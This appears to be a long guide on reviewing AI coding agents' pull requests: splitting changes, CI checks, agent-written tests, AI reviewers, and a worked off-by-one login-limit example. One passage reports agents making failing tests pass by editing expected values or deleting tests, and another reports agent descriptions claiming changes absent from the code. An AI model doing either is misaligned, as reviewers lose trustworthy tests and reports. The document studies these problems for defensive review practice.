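Agents seem to mix purposes in one pull request more often than people do. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. In a sample of the merged pull requests, 39.9% of those made with Claude Code served several purposes, against 12.2% of the others. The median Claude Code pull request added 48 lines, compared with 24 for the others. Much of this mixing is harmless, though, because the most common combinations paired tests with either a feature, a restructuring or a bug fix.

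Maintainers are slightly less likely to merge larger pull requests from agents. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents, of which maintainers merged 71%. When a merged and an unmerged pull request are picked at random, the unmerged one has more changed lines a little under 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. Failed automated checks were a better sign of rejection than size, though one maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

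Maintainers seldom say they rejected a change because of its size. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, they gave that reason for only 3 of 92 rejections, but they gave no reason for 59. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by GitHub's Copilot that maintainers had closed without comment. The 41 merged fixes and the 70 rejected ones were similar in size, but the projects differed. Those behind the merged fixes had accepted 77% of earlier pull requests from agents, compared with 45% for those behind the rejected fixes.

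Acceptance is a poor measure of review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), whose researchers read 717 pull requests written by agents, concludes that the outcome reflects a project's way of working as well as the agent's ability. A change may also be merged without anyone reading it. Reviewers' effort is a better measure, and *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that a pull request's size is more closely related to the number of comments and reviews it receives than earlier research found size to be to merging time. According to Bauer (2025), in *The executive's guide*, engineering teams told GitHub that they keep changes small so that writing code quickly doesn't produce pull requests too large to review effectively.

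A split history may also help whoever repairs the code later. Jiang and colleagues asked agents to fix 453 patches that had broken existing tests. With the split history and the result of a `bisect` search, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. On a smaller sample, two of four other models improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The experiment can't separate the effect of the split from that of the search, and no people took part.

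### What splitting costs and where it fails

In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe asks whether splitting a 40,000-line change into 4,000 ten-line diffs makes it any better. He argues that a reviewer can read every diff and still miss whether the change is the right one, because they took no part in the reasoning behind it. Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and he wants teams to rely more on automated checks during deployment. But he is right about small diffs. For example, one diff might make the counter store delete failures after ten minutes to keep its table small, while another makes the limit count failures over 15 minutes. Each diff looks correct by itself, but together they let an attacker make five guesses every ten minutes instead of every 15.

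A design check beforehand deals with part of this. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, advises developers making large changes to give reviewers a design document that covers the problem, the proposed solution and the alternatives. For a task as small as the login limit, the written plan can serve as that document, as long as the reviewer reads it too. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer may not see the riskiest decisions in a compact diff, even when its tests pass. The riskiest decision here is probably to lock the account, since a stranger can trigger the lock on purpose. A reviewer is more likely to notice that decision in a plan than in 60 lines of code.

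The remaining answer is for the reviewer to read the combined diff once, after reading the four pieces and before the limit goes live. By then the reviewer knows what each piece does, so they can look at how the pieces fit together and see the ten minutes and the 15 together.

Every pull request also takes a fixed amount of work. Someone has to describe it, wait for its checks and find a reviewer, who has to remember what it is for. Splitting a change that already has a single purpose only adds to this work. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, reviewers with two pull requests took a median of 375 seconds to find their second fault, against 222 for those with one. The researchers attributed the delay to switching between pull requests, but only six people in each group found a second fault and the difference wasn't significant. If a small pull request waits as long as a large one,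 four reviewed one after another could also take four times as long. A team can avoid most of this by giving the whole stack to one reviewer. It can also put the four commits into a single pull request and review them one by one, as long as nobody squashes them when merging.

Some changes don't split well. If a developer renames a function that 200 files use, all 200 have to change together or the program breaks. The best they can do is keep everything else out of that change and make it with a renaming tool, so the reviewer can check the command and a sample of the files. Moving data to a new format is easier to split. The developer can add the new column, fill it while the old one still works, switch the program over and delete the old column some weeks later. Each step runs alone, but nobody can undo the deletion without a backup. Google says changes that can't be split are extremely rare.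 It suggests looking for a way to restructure the code so that the main change is smaller and, failing that, asking the reviewers to agree before writing a large one.

Splitting shortens the reading only if it removes code. At 400 lines an hour, 1,150 lines take almost three hours, whether in one piece or in ten. The four login changes take about 65 minutes, and all of the saving comes from the 720 lines that the developer refused. Reading the combined diff again uses up as much as an hour of that saving. The developer also had to go through all 1,150 lines to decide which to refuse. A line in the plan such as "no reformatting, no new pages, no new libraries" might have kept the agent from writing the refused ones.

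## Running automated checks before a person reads the change

Programs should check the first of the four login changes before anyone reads it. Most teams have a server run the same checks on every pull request, a practice known as continuous integration (CI). The checks require few resources and work as well on the fortieth change of the day as on the first. They also save the reviewer from reading a change that stops the program from starting.

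Each check covers only a narrow issue, though. The table lists eight, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The exception is the AI reviewer, a language model that reads the diff and comments on it. It usually costs less than a proof, but it comes last because it gives an opinion instead of a pass or fail like the others.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A fault in the login limit that could still get through |
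|---|---|---|
| Build and type checker | The program starts, and the code gets numbers where it needs numbers | The counting code treats `minutes=15` as 15 seconds |
| Linter | The code follows the project's style rules and avoids common slips | The limit is 50 instead of five |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that someone wrote down earlier still works | The limit never takes effect, and no old test tries six wrong passwords |
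| New tests | The code does what the tests' author expected in a few cases | The author misunderstood the rule |
| Security scanner | The code has none of the dangerous patterns the scanner looks for | The mobile app logs in by a route that skips the limit |
| Mutation testing | The tests fail when a tool plants small faults in the code | Two failures at the same instant count as one |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every possible input | A stranger locks customers out, which the property doesn't forbid |
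| AI reviewer | One model found nothing to object to in one reading | Another pull request deletes failures after ten minutes |

### Builds, linters and existing tests

Type checkers and linters both read the code without running it, and usually finish in seconds. A type checker might report that `count_failures` returns text where the login code needs a number. A linter looks for violations of the project's style and for mistakes such as unused variables.

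Automated checks would find many problems in some agents' work. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It then examined 15 of the resulting pull requests by hand and found formatting, linting or typing problems in 11. That model is old now, and these problems are easy to fix because an agent can run the linter and correct what it reports. If the agent's standing instructions tell it to do so before it stops, the reviewer shouldn't have to deal with these problems.

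Existing tests take longer, from seconds to hours, and protect behaviour the project already had. They are most useful for the restructuring at the bottom of the login stack, where behaviour isn't supposed to change, and much less useful for new code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which drew on 532 pull requests in Java and 4,350 in Python, found that the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

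If no test runs the changed lines, passing tests are no evidence that the new code works. Even when a test runs a line, it may not check the result. Reviewers can ask for a coverage report, which marks the changed lines that no test ran, and start by reading those.

### When the agent writes both the code and the test

The main gap in automated checking is that new behaviour needs new tests, and the agent usually writes those too. A test compares the code's result with the result expected by whoever wrote the test. If the agent misunderstood the task, the code and the test will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass.

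Suppose the agent takes "five failed logins in 15 minutes" to mean that the site should lock the account for 15 minutes after the fifth failure, but the shop wanted the account to open again once the oldest of the five failures was more than 15 minutes old. The two rules give almost the same result if a customer types five wrong passwords within a few seconds. But if the customer fails at 9:00, 9:03, 9:06, 9:09 and 9:12, the shop's rule lets them try again just after 9:15, while the agent's rule keeps them out until 9:27. The agent then writes a test that expects the account to be locked at 9:20. The test passes, and adding more tests based on the same reading wouldn't reveal the mistake.

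A person can fix this by supplying the expected results. Before the agent starts, the developer can write down four or five cases in plain language, such as "After failed logins at 9:00, 9:03, 9:06, 9:09 and 9:12, the right password at 9:16 lets the user in." The agent can turn these into tests. If nobody wrote cases in advance, the reviewer can start by reading the expected values in the agent's tests.

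Some tests check hardly anything. An assertion is the line in a test that compares the actual result with the expected one, and a test without one passes as long as the code doesn't crash. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests and classified 80.2% as having weak or no explicit checks.

Two other studies, however, compared agents' tests with people's and did not find the agents' much weaker. According to Milanese et al. (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, tests from agent-supported pull requests contained an explicit check more often than developers' tests in all three contexts they examined. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports no clear gap in the strength of assertions, contrary to its initial expectation. It rated 14.63% of the agents' assertions as weak, only somewhat more than in the human-written tests. Banik's results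 may differ because Banik classified each change to a test file, and a change that only renames something adds no assertion. Agents' tests are therefore probably not much emptier than people's, but the mere presence of a test file in the diff means little.

Agents can also make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the code. Milanese et al. cite earlier reports of agents that edited the test's expected value or deleted the test, but they couldn't determine from their own data whether agents weaken existing tests more often than developers do. A team can guard against this with little effort by having the CI server run the main branch's version of existing tests, even if the pull request edits or deletes them. If a test does need to change, the reviewer will see the old version fail and can ask why.

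### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

If people write the tests and the agent never sees them, the shared misunderstanding can't arise in the same way. METR has twice measured how reliably passing tests indicate a good change under those conditions.

The 2025 study ran the agent's code for 18 tasks against tests from the developers who had originally done those tasks. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR examined 15 pull requests by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. Of those four, one got the core of the task wrong, three had faulty or missing documentation, and none had adequate tests of its own. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of those four, about a third of the time the original developers took for a whole task. These are rough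 judgements about very few pull requests, by people who don't maintain the projects.

In a second, larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 pull requests by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems that uses tests to judge solutions. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed those tests.

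The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the most an agent could be expected to reach and scaled the agents' results to match. Even after this scaling, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The average test score was 24 percentage points higher than the average maintainer score. Without the scaling, the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the changes that passed the tests.

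Some of these rejections were about verbose code or the project's conventions. In others, the change broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can, and METR doesn't rule out that they would have done better with feedback. The maintainers also had no CI results to look at, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller today. Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests missed a fault.

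### Security scanners, mutation testing and proofs

A security scanner looks for known dangerous patterns, such as a database query that includes text straight from a visitor. Better scanners also trace how data moves through the program. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 Python programming tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, found an average of 0.82 problems per program written by Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.03 per program written by the small model Haiku 4.5.

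The models then tried to repair their code. They reduced the number of findings by 42% when given comments from another model, and by 57% when also given the scanners' results. The second figure slightly overstates how much the scanners' results helped, because the same tools supplied the advice and measured the outcome. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new kind of problem. The team should therefore rerun every check after each fix, including the ones that passed earlier.

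Scanners miss whole classes of faults. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had five models write 250 programs, and their own tool proved faults in 90 of them. Six well-known scanners together flagged two of the 90. In the typical case, a C program calculates the memory needed for `n` four-byte integers by multiplying `n` by four. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the result is too big for a 32-bit number and wraps round to four. The program then reserves space for one integer but writes more than a billion. A scanner that looks for patterns can miss this because the multiplication looks ordinary.

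Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool, and the 90 faults are by definition the kind it is good at proving. The scanners' 97.8% miss rate therefore applies to faults of that kind, not to security faults in general. For an online shop written in Python, a password in a log file would be a greater risk than these faults, and scanners can often find it.

Mutation testing checks the tests instead of the code. A tool makes a small change to the program and reruns the tests to see whether any fail. Suppose a site should refuse further logins after five wrong passwords, and the tool changes `>= 5` to `>= 4`. If the agent's only test enters five wrong passwords and checks that the site refuses the sixth attempt, the test passes with either limit and misses the fault. To catch it, the agent has to add a test in which a customer fails four times and then gets in with the right password.

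Mutation testing can take a lot of computing time. If the tool plants 100 faults in the 60 lines of code for the login limit, and the relevant tests take 30 seconds for each fault, the run takes 50 minutes. That is reasonable for the login limit but wasteful for a change to a button's colour. Mutation testing also can't reveal a misunderstood requirement. The test that expects a locked account at 9:20 would score well despite checking the wrong rule, because it fails whenever a planted fault changes that rule.

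A formal proof covers every input, while a test covers only a few. Someone states a property in mathematical form, for example that the system never checks more than five wrong passwords on one account in any 15 minutes. A program called a solver then either shows that the property always holds or finds an input that breaks it. Blain and Noiseux used a solver called Z3 to find such inputs and so prove that faults exist. They ran seven of the faults they found, and six caused an actual failure.

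A proof is also limited by its assumptions about the rest of the system. Z3's search for a harmful `n` allowed any value, but in a real program other code may block the harmful ones. A proof about the login limit would likewise assume that the shared table records every failure and that the servers' clocks agree. Writing the property also takes skill, so few teams would do it for a web shop, though they might for the code that encrypts payments.

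### What AI reviewers find

All the checks so far depend on a rule or expected result that somebody has specified. An AI reviewer needs neither, so it can comment on things nobody thought to specify. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of how well this works. It collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, and each change had a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found afterwards. The AI reviewers could search the whole project but weren't told that there was a bug. Three other models then judged whether any of a reviewer's top five comments identified the bug.

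Claude Opus 5 found the most bugs, 71.9%, and averaged $2.97 and ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%. Instructions that encouraged a wider search raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost by about 10%.

Results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two large private projects at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible from the diff alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but Yang and colleagues calculate that this explains only a fifth of the drop. Memorization may explain some of the rest, because the open-source changes go back to 2015 and the models may have seen the later fixes in training, which can't have happened with private code. AI reviewers also did worse on large diffs and on diffs that mix code with tests and settings, so splitting a change probably helps them too.

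A second benchmark produced much less encouraging results. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects, and the best two found about a third of the known bugs. Weaker models and harder bugs probably explain most of the difference between the benchmarks. All the bugs in CR-Bench had got past human review. GPT-5-mini, the only model in both studies, found 33.7% of them, and 33.4% of the bugs in the other benchmark that were discovered after the merge. The similarity may be partly luck, since the projects and set-ups differed.

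Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs in CR-Bench, even though the models that judged its comments rated 78% of them useful. A team that asked its developers whether the comments were helpful could therefore be satisfied with a tool that missed most of the bugs. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing an automated reviewer on known defects before relying on it. Any team with a few years of bug fixes can do this with its own code.

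False alarms are harder to count because somebody has to decide whether each comment was right. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change in the bug benchmarks, but the scoring only checked for the one known bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models correct programs along with their requirements and found that the models frequently judged the code to be wrong. A reviewer that flags correct code on every pull request creates work for the author and gives people a reason to stop reading its comments.

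In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted roughly the same number from each, about 14,600 from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people. They did not adopt about 73,000 suggestions from AI reviewers, more than six times the roughly 11,000 from people.

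Not all of the unused AI suggestions were wrong. Zhong, Noei and colleagues looked at 383 that had received a reply. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment had been worth making. These proportions may not hold for unused suggestions that nobody replied to, and more than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

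AI and human reviewers also commented on different things. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement. In 31% of their comments on code written by other people, human reviewers asked about the author's reasons or tried to understand the change. If an AI reviewer never asks why the shop wants to lock accounts, it will not find out that nobody had considered that strangers could lock them on purpose.

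### Models that review their own work

Many teams have the same agent write and review the code. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and the respondents may not be typical. In 94% of the 928 conversations in open-source projects where an agent commented on an agent's code, the agent was commenting on its own code.

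In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This checking catches false alarms, but not faults that the AI reviewer missed.

Models recognise many of their own mistakes when asked. Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review the security of their own programs, all with proven faults, and the models recognised 70 of 89. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its faulty programs, and GPT-4o recognised 12 of 18. Because every program was faulty, a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100%. Asking specifically about security also narrowed the search considerably.

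*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested ten models on updating old code to a modern form, which should have left its behaviour unchanged. Each model then judged whether its own update had changed the behaviour. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 83 of these (31.7%). Hardly any model was close to that average. Five approved almost none of their errors, and the other five approved between 20% and 100%. How often a model made errors didn't predict how well it spotted them, so a team can't assume that a model that makes few errors will catch the ones it does make.

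In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a review by a different model catches more errors than a second review by the same one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. However, that pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Using a cheap model from another company gave no improvement. Song works alone and had to discard some records of doubtful origin, so the study is weak evidence for the common advice to use two vendors.

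### How much several checks miss together

Teams combine tests, an AI reviewer and a person in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults, and that the tests miss 30% of them, the AI reviewer 40% and the person 50%. If the misses are independent, a fault that gets past one check is no harder for the next than any other fault. The tests then let through 30 faults, the AI reviewer lets through 12 of those, and the person lets through six:

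0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%

But the 12 faults that reach the person are the ones that neither the tests nor the AI reviewer could find, and many will be hard for a person to find too. If the person misses 80% of them, 9.6 faults remain instead of six. If the AI reviewer also misses 70% of what gets past the tests, 21 faults reach the person and 16.8 remain. In the worst case, the AI reviewer and the person both miss every fault that the tests miss, and all 30 remain.

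A team can't tell these cases apart using only the separate miss rates. A reviewer who misses, on average, 9.6 of the 12 faults left by the automated checks can still have an overall detection rate of 50% if they would catch about 54% of the other 88. To find out how well the layers work together, the team has to look at which faults each one misses.

The 1,000 open-source changes allow such a comparison for people and an AI reviewer. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but 35.8% of those they had let through. It was clearly useful, but it did worse on the bugs people most needed it to catch. Together, people and the model missed 17.9% of the bugs. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 14%, since the model missed 28.1% overall and people missed half. People missed half because of how Yang and colleagues built the collection, so that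 figure doesn't measure reviewers in general, but the difference between 20.4% and 35.8% doesn't depend on it.

Tests, AI reviewers and people can all miss the same problem. For example, if each server keeps its own count of failures, a test on one server passes, and the diff looks correct to both the AI reviewer and the person. Both reviewers may also be misled by the same text. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on an inaccurate description of the change or a wrong comment in the code. AI reviews can also affect what people notice. In a controlled study of expert developers that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews drew people's attention to more minor problems, but didn't help them find more serious ones or save them time.

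So it makes more sense to give each check different information than to add another check of the same kind. For the login limit, a test can start two copies of the server and alternate the wrong passwords between them. The AI reviewer can get the shop's original request along with the agent's description, and be told to run the code as well as read it. Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its steps. The tests can take their expected results from the developer's list of times and outcomes, so the agent doesn't invent them.

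## Reading the diff and deciding whether to approve it

Suppose the team has merged the restructuring and the counter store, and the third pull request, the 60-line login limit itself, is waiting for review. All the automated checks have passed, and the AI reviewer had no comments. The agent's description reads "Blocks an account after five failed logins in 15 minutes. Adds tests. All tests pass." A colleague of the developer now has to decide whether the change goes in. A sensible order of work is:

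1. Restate the request.
2. Compare the list of changed files with it.
3. Look for changes to permissions, dependencies, build scripts, checks and existing tests.
4. Read the tests.
5. Read the core logic.
6. Run the change.
7. Ask the submitter to explain one decision.
8. Approve the change, return it or reject it.

The quick steps come first because any of them can end the review. The order above is a default, since good reviewers don't follow a fixed script. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which observed reviewers recommended by other people, describes their strategies as opportunistic. The experiments described below test only parts of this order.

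### The request and the agent's summary

The reviewer first restates the shop's request in their own words, with an example at the boundary, before reading the agent's description. Here the restatement might be, "After five wrong passwords in 15 minutes, the site refuses the sixth attempt, even if the password is right." This takes a minute. A reviewer who skips it ends up checking the code against the agent's own understanding of the task.

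The model's description is useful as a list of claims to check, but it isn't evidence that the code works. The same model wrote the description, the code and the tests, so a misreading of the request can affect all three. The login limit passes all its tests, but that doesn't show that it does what was requested.

Some descriptions don't match the code they come with. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents matched the code. The score was based on whether the description was long enough for the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. They found a serious mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub's Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. They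 also sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by hand, including milder cases. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the code, and 22.0% left out significant changes.

The 1.7% figure is rough. In a hand-checked sample, the score missed 45% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

Pull requests with a serious mismatch took 55.8 hours to merge on average, against 16.0 for the others, and maintainers accepted only 28.3% of them, against 80.0% of the others. The link remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change. These figures don't establish that a bad description delays a merge by 40 hours, because maintainers merged only 115 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and the clearest delay was in those from OpenAI's Codex. Copilot's mismatched pull requests merged faster than its others, though the difference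 could be due to chance. Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and maintainers accepted only eight of its 234. Some of those were probably drafts that the agent had opened and never finished, so there was nothing to merge.

The description of the login limit would pass a test like this one because it's about the right length, it mentions tests, and a test file did change. Its only error is about what happens on the sixth attempt, and somebody has to read the diff to find it.

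### The list of files and the lines that can do the most harm

A change that limits logins should touch `login.py` and its test file. If a third file has changed, either the task needed something the reviewer hadn't thought of or the agent did something nobody asked for, and the reviewer should find out which before reading on. If the description mentions tests but no test file has changed, the review can stop there. Gong and colleagues suggest similar quick checks of whether the diff is empty, whether the description is too short for the amount of code, and whether it still contains filler such as "I'm starting to work on it".

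Next, the reviewer looks through the whole diff for a few kinds of line that can do far more harm than their length suggests:

- **Permissions.** One line in a settings file can let every automated job write to the repository.
- **Dependencies.** A new package may run its own installer on the machine of everyone who builds the project.
- **Build scripts.** These run with the developer's access, and often with the CI server's passwords.
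- **Deleted checks.** An agent that moves a function can leave behind the line that made sure the visitor was an administrator. Lines with a minus sign are easy to skim past.
- **Altered tests.** If the agent changed what an old test expects, or marked it to be skipped, a pass no longer means what it did last week.

This step comes first for two reasons. Changes to the tests or the build can make the automated results worthless, and the reviewer is about to rely on those results. The reviewer will also run the change later, and shouldn't run a build script on their own computer before reading it.

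The login limit contains none of these, so this step takes only a minute or two.

### Finding the fault in the tests

The reviewer now opens the test file and reads the values that each test expects:

```diff
+def test_blocks_after_too_many_failures():
+    for attempt in range(6):
+        assert log_in("ana", "wrong") == "Wrong name or password."
+    assert log_in("ana", "wrong") == "Too many attempts. Try again later."
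```

The test enters a wrong password six times, expecting the ordinary answer each time, and expects a refusal only on the seventh attempt. The reviewer's restatement of the request puts the refusal on the sixth. The reviewer has therefore found the fault without reading any of the code being tested.

Someone who skipped the first step could easily miss it, because the test passes, its name sounds right, and six attempts seem natural for testing a limit of five.

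The cause is in `login.py`:

```diff
+    if count_failures(account, minutes=15) > 5:
+        return "Too many attempts. Try again later."
```

The code blocks an account only when it has more than five failures. Whether that is wrong depends on lines further down, where the program records a failure after checking the password. On the sixth attempt the count is therefore still five, so the site checks the password and lets the visitor in if it's right. If the program had recorded each attempt before testing the count, `> 5` would have been correct. The reviewer has to read the code around a condition like this, including code that the diff doesn't show, before deciding that it's a mistake.

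While reading the logic, the reviewer can check other edge cases. For example, when the program refuses an attempt, it returns before recording anything, so the attempt doesn't prolong the wait, which is what the shop wanted.

Most of the automated checks passed because they never compare the code with the shop's request:

- The type checker and the linter accept both `> 5` and `>= 5`, since each compares two numbers.
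- No existing test tries six wrong passwords.
- The security scanner looks for dangerous patterns, and a limit that is one too high isn't one of them.
- Mutation testing would give this test a good score, because the test fails as soon as the tool changes `> 5` to `>= 5`.
- The example that the developer wrote down beforehand, in which the right password works at 9:16 after five failures between 9:00 and 9:12, passes too. By 9:16, only four of those failures are less than 15 minutes old. An example with the right password at 9:13 would have failed.

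The AI reviewer had the best chance of catching the error, because the description and the code differ by one attempt, but it missed it.

The damage would be small, since an attacker could make 24 guesses an hour at one account instead of 20. The same mistake in a limit on refunds could cost the shop money every day.

### Whether the reading order matters

GitHub lists files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested how this affects the review of files at the bottom. They planted two faults in a change of five short files and asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review it without telling them about the faults. One fault was much like the one in the login limit. Customers at membership levels two to four should have received a discount, but the condition read `> 2`, so those at level two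 didn't get it.

The fault was found by 34 of the 56 people for whom the file containing it came first, and by 18 of the 50 for whom it came last. Position made no significant difference to whether people found the other fault, a missing `break` that let one case run on into the next. Participants had the first file on their screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them said afterwards that position hadn't affected whether they found the faults.

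The effect is much harder to see in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) took files from 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to change the same file fixed a bug in it. It did for 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. This effect is very small, and the measure is crude because the later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change. They also found that each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any one file by about 8.7%.

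Reviewers can read the files in an order other than alphabetical. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers thought alphabetical order was best. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a trial with 29 expert reviewers in which putting the most problematic files first led to 23% more comments, though more comments don't necessarily mean more faults found.

Some evidence also supports reading the tests first. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports a controlled experiment in which people who did this found the same share of the faults in the program, and more of the faults in the tests, than those who didn't. Finding faults in the tests matters more when an agent wrote them.

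### Running the change and questioning the submitter

The reviewer then starts a copy of the shop with a test database and types five wrong passwords, then the right one. The site lets them in. This check takes a few minutes and would reveal the fault even to someone who had misread both the test and the condition. It can also reveal problems that are hard to see in a diff, such as an error page where the message should be, but it covers only a few cases.

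The question to the submitter, by contrast, is meant to find out whether any person understands the change. It should be about a decision that the description doesn't explain. For example, a successful login doesn't reset the count in this code. Once the condition reads `>= 5`, a customer who mistypes four times, gets in, logs out and mistypes once more within the 15 minutes will be locked out. The reviewer could ask why the developer didn't clear the count. A good answer is that clearing it would give an attacker five new guesses every time the real customer logged in. A developer who can explain this has thought about the change, but one who pastes the question into the agent and sends back the reply hasn't, even if the reply is correct. The team will then have nobody to ask when the limit causes problems in six months.

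One question is usually enough. If the submitter can't answer it, the reviewer can return the change and ask them to read it first.

### Approving, returning or rejecting

The reviewer approves when they can explain why the important cases work and have no open question that could change the decision. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* argues that whoever presses the merge button is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote it. GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in leaving that responsibility with its customers, but most teams already hold the person who merges accountable.

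Returning the change is right when its purpose is sound and the submitter can fix what is wrong, as with the login limit. The most useful comment describes the failing case: "After five wrong passwords, the right one still lets me in. The request says the site must refuse the sixth attempt." If the reviewer writes only "Use `>=`", the agent will change the condition, its own test will fail, and it will have to guess whether the condition or the test is right. When the new version arrives, the reviewer reads what has changed since the last one and repeats the trial with five wrong passwords.

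Rejecting a change makes sense when it solves the wrong problem, when it consists mostly of work nobody asked for, or when no person can explain it. If an agent wrote the change, rejecting it is often quicker than going through a long series of corrections, because the developer can write a better request and have a new version within the hour.

### Checklists

A team might turn the eight steps into a checklist. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a security checklist on 150 people, most of them professional developers. Everyone reviewed a change with two security faults: a risky encryption method and an error message that revealed sensitive information. The researchers told them to assume that the code compiled and passed all tests, which put them in roughly the same position as someone reviewing an agent's change after the automated checks.

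One group received no further instructions. A second was asked to look for security problems. A third was asked the same and given a general security checklist to complete, and a fourth had a short checklist written for this change and its faults. People asked to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find them than those who weren't. Neither checklist significantly improved on the request alone.

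Earlier results on checklists are mixed. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference in faults found, effort or false alarms between reviewers with and without a checklist. Braz and colleagues cite other studies in which checklists helped students. A checklist may therefore help people who are new to reviewing. For others, a specific request probably helps more. For example, the developer could write on the pull request, "Please look for any way to get a sixth guess."

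### How reviewers say they decide

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they review changes by people and changes written mainly by AI. Each person answered the same questions about both. Nearly two thirds, 64.9%, gave AI-authored changes a lower rating for initial trust, 24.3% gave both the same rating, and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. The answers also differed on what it takes to approve a change:

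| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often convinces me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often convince me | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| If I can't settle a doubt in time, I block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If I can't settle a doubt in time, I approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Unclear ownership is a main reason for me to stop reviewing | 14.6% | 29.3% |

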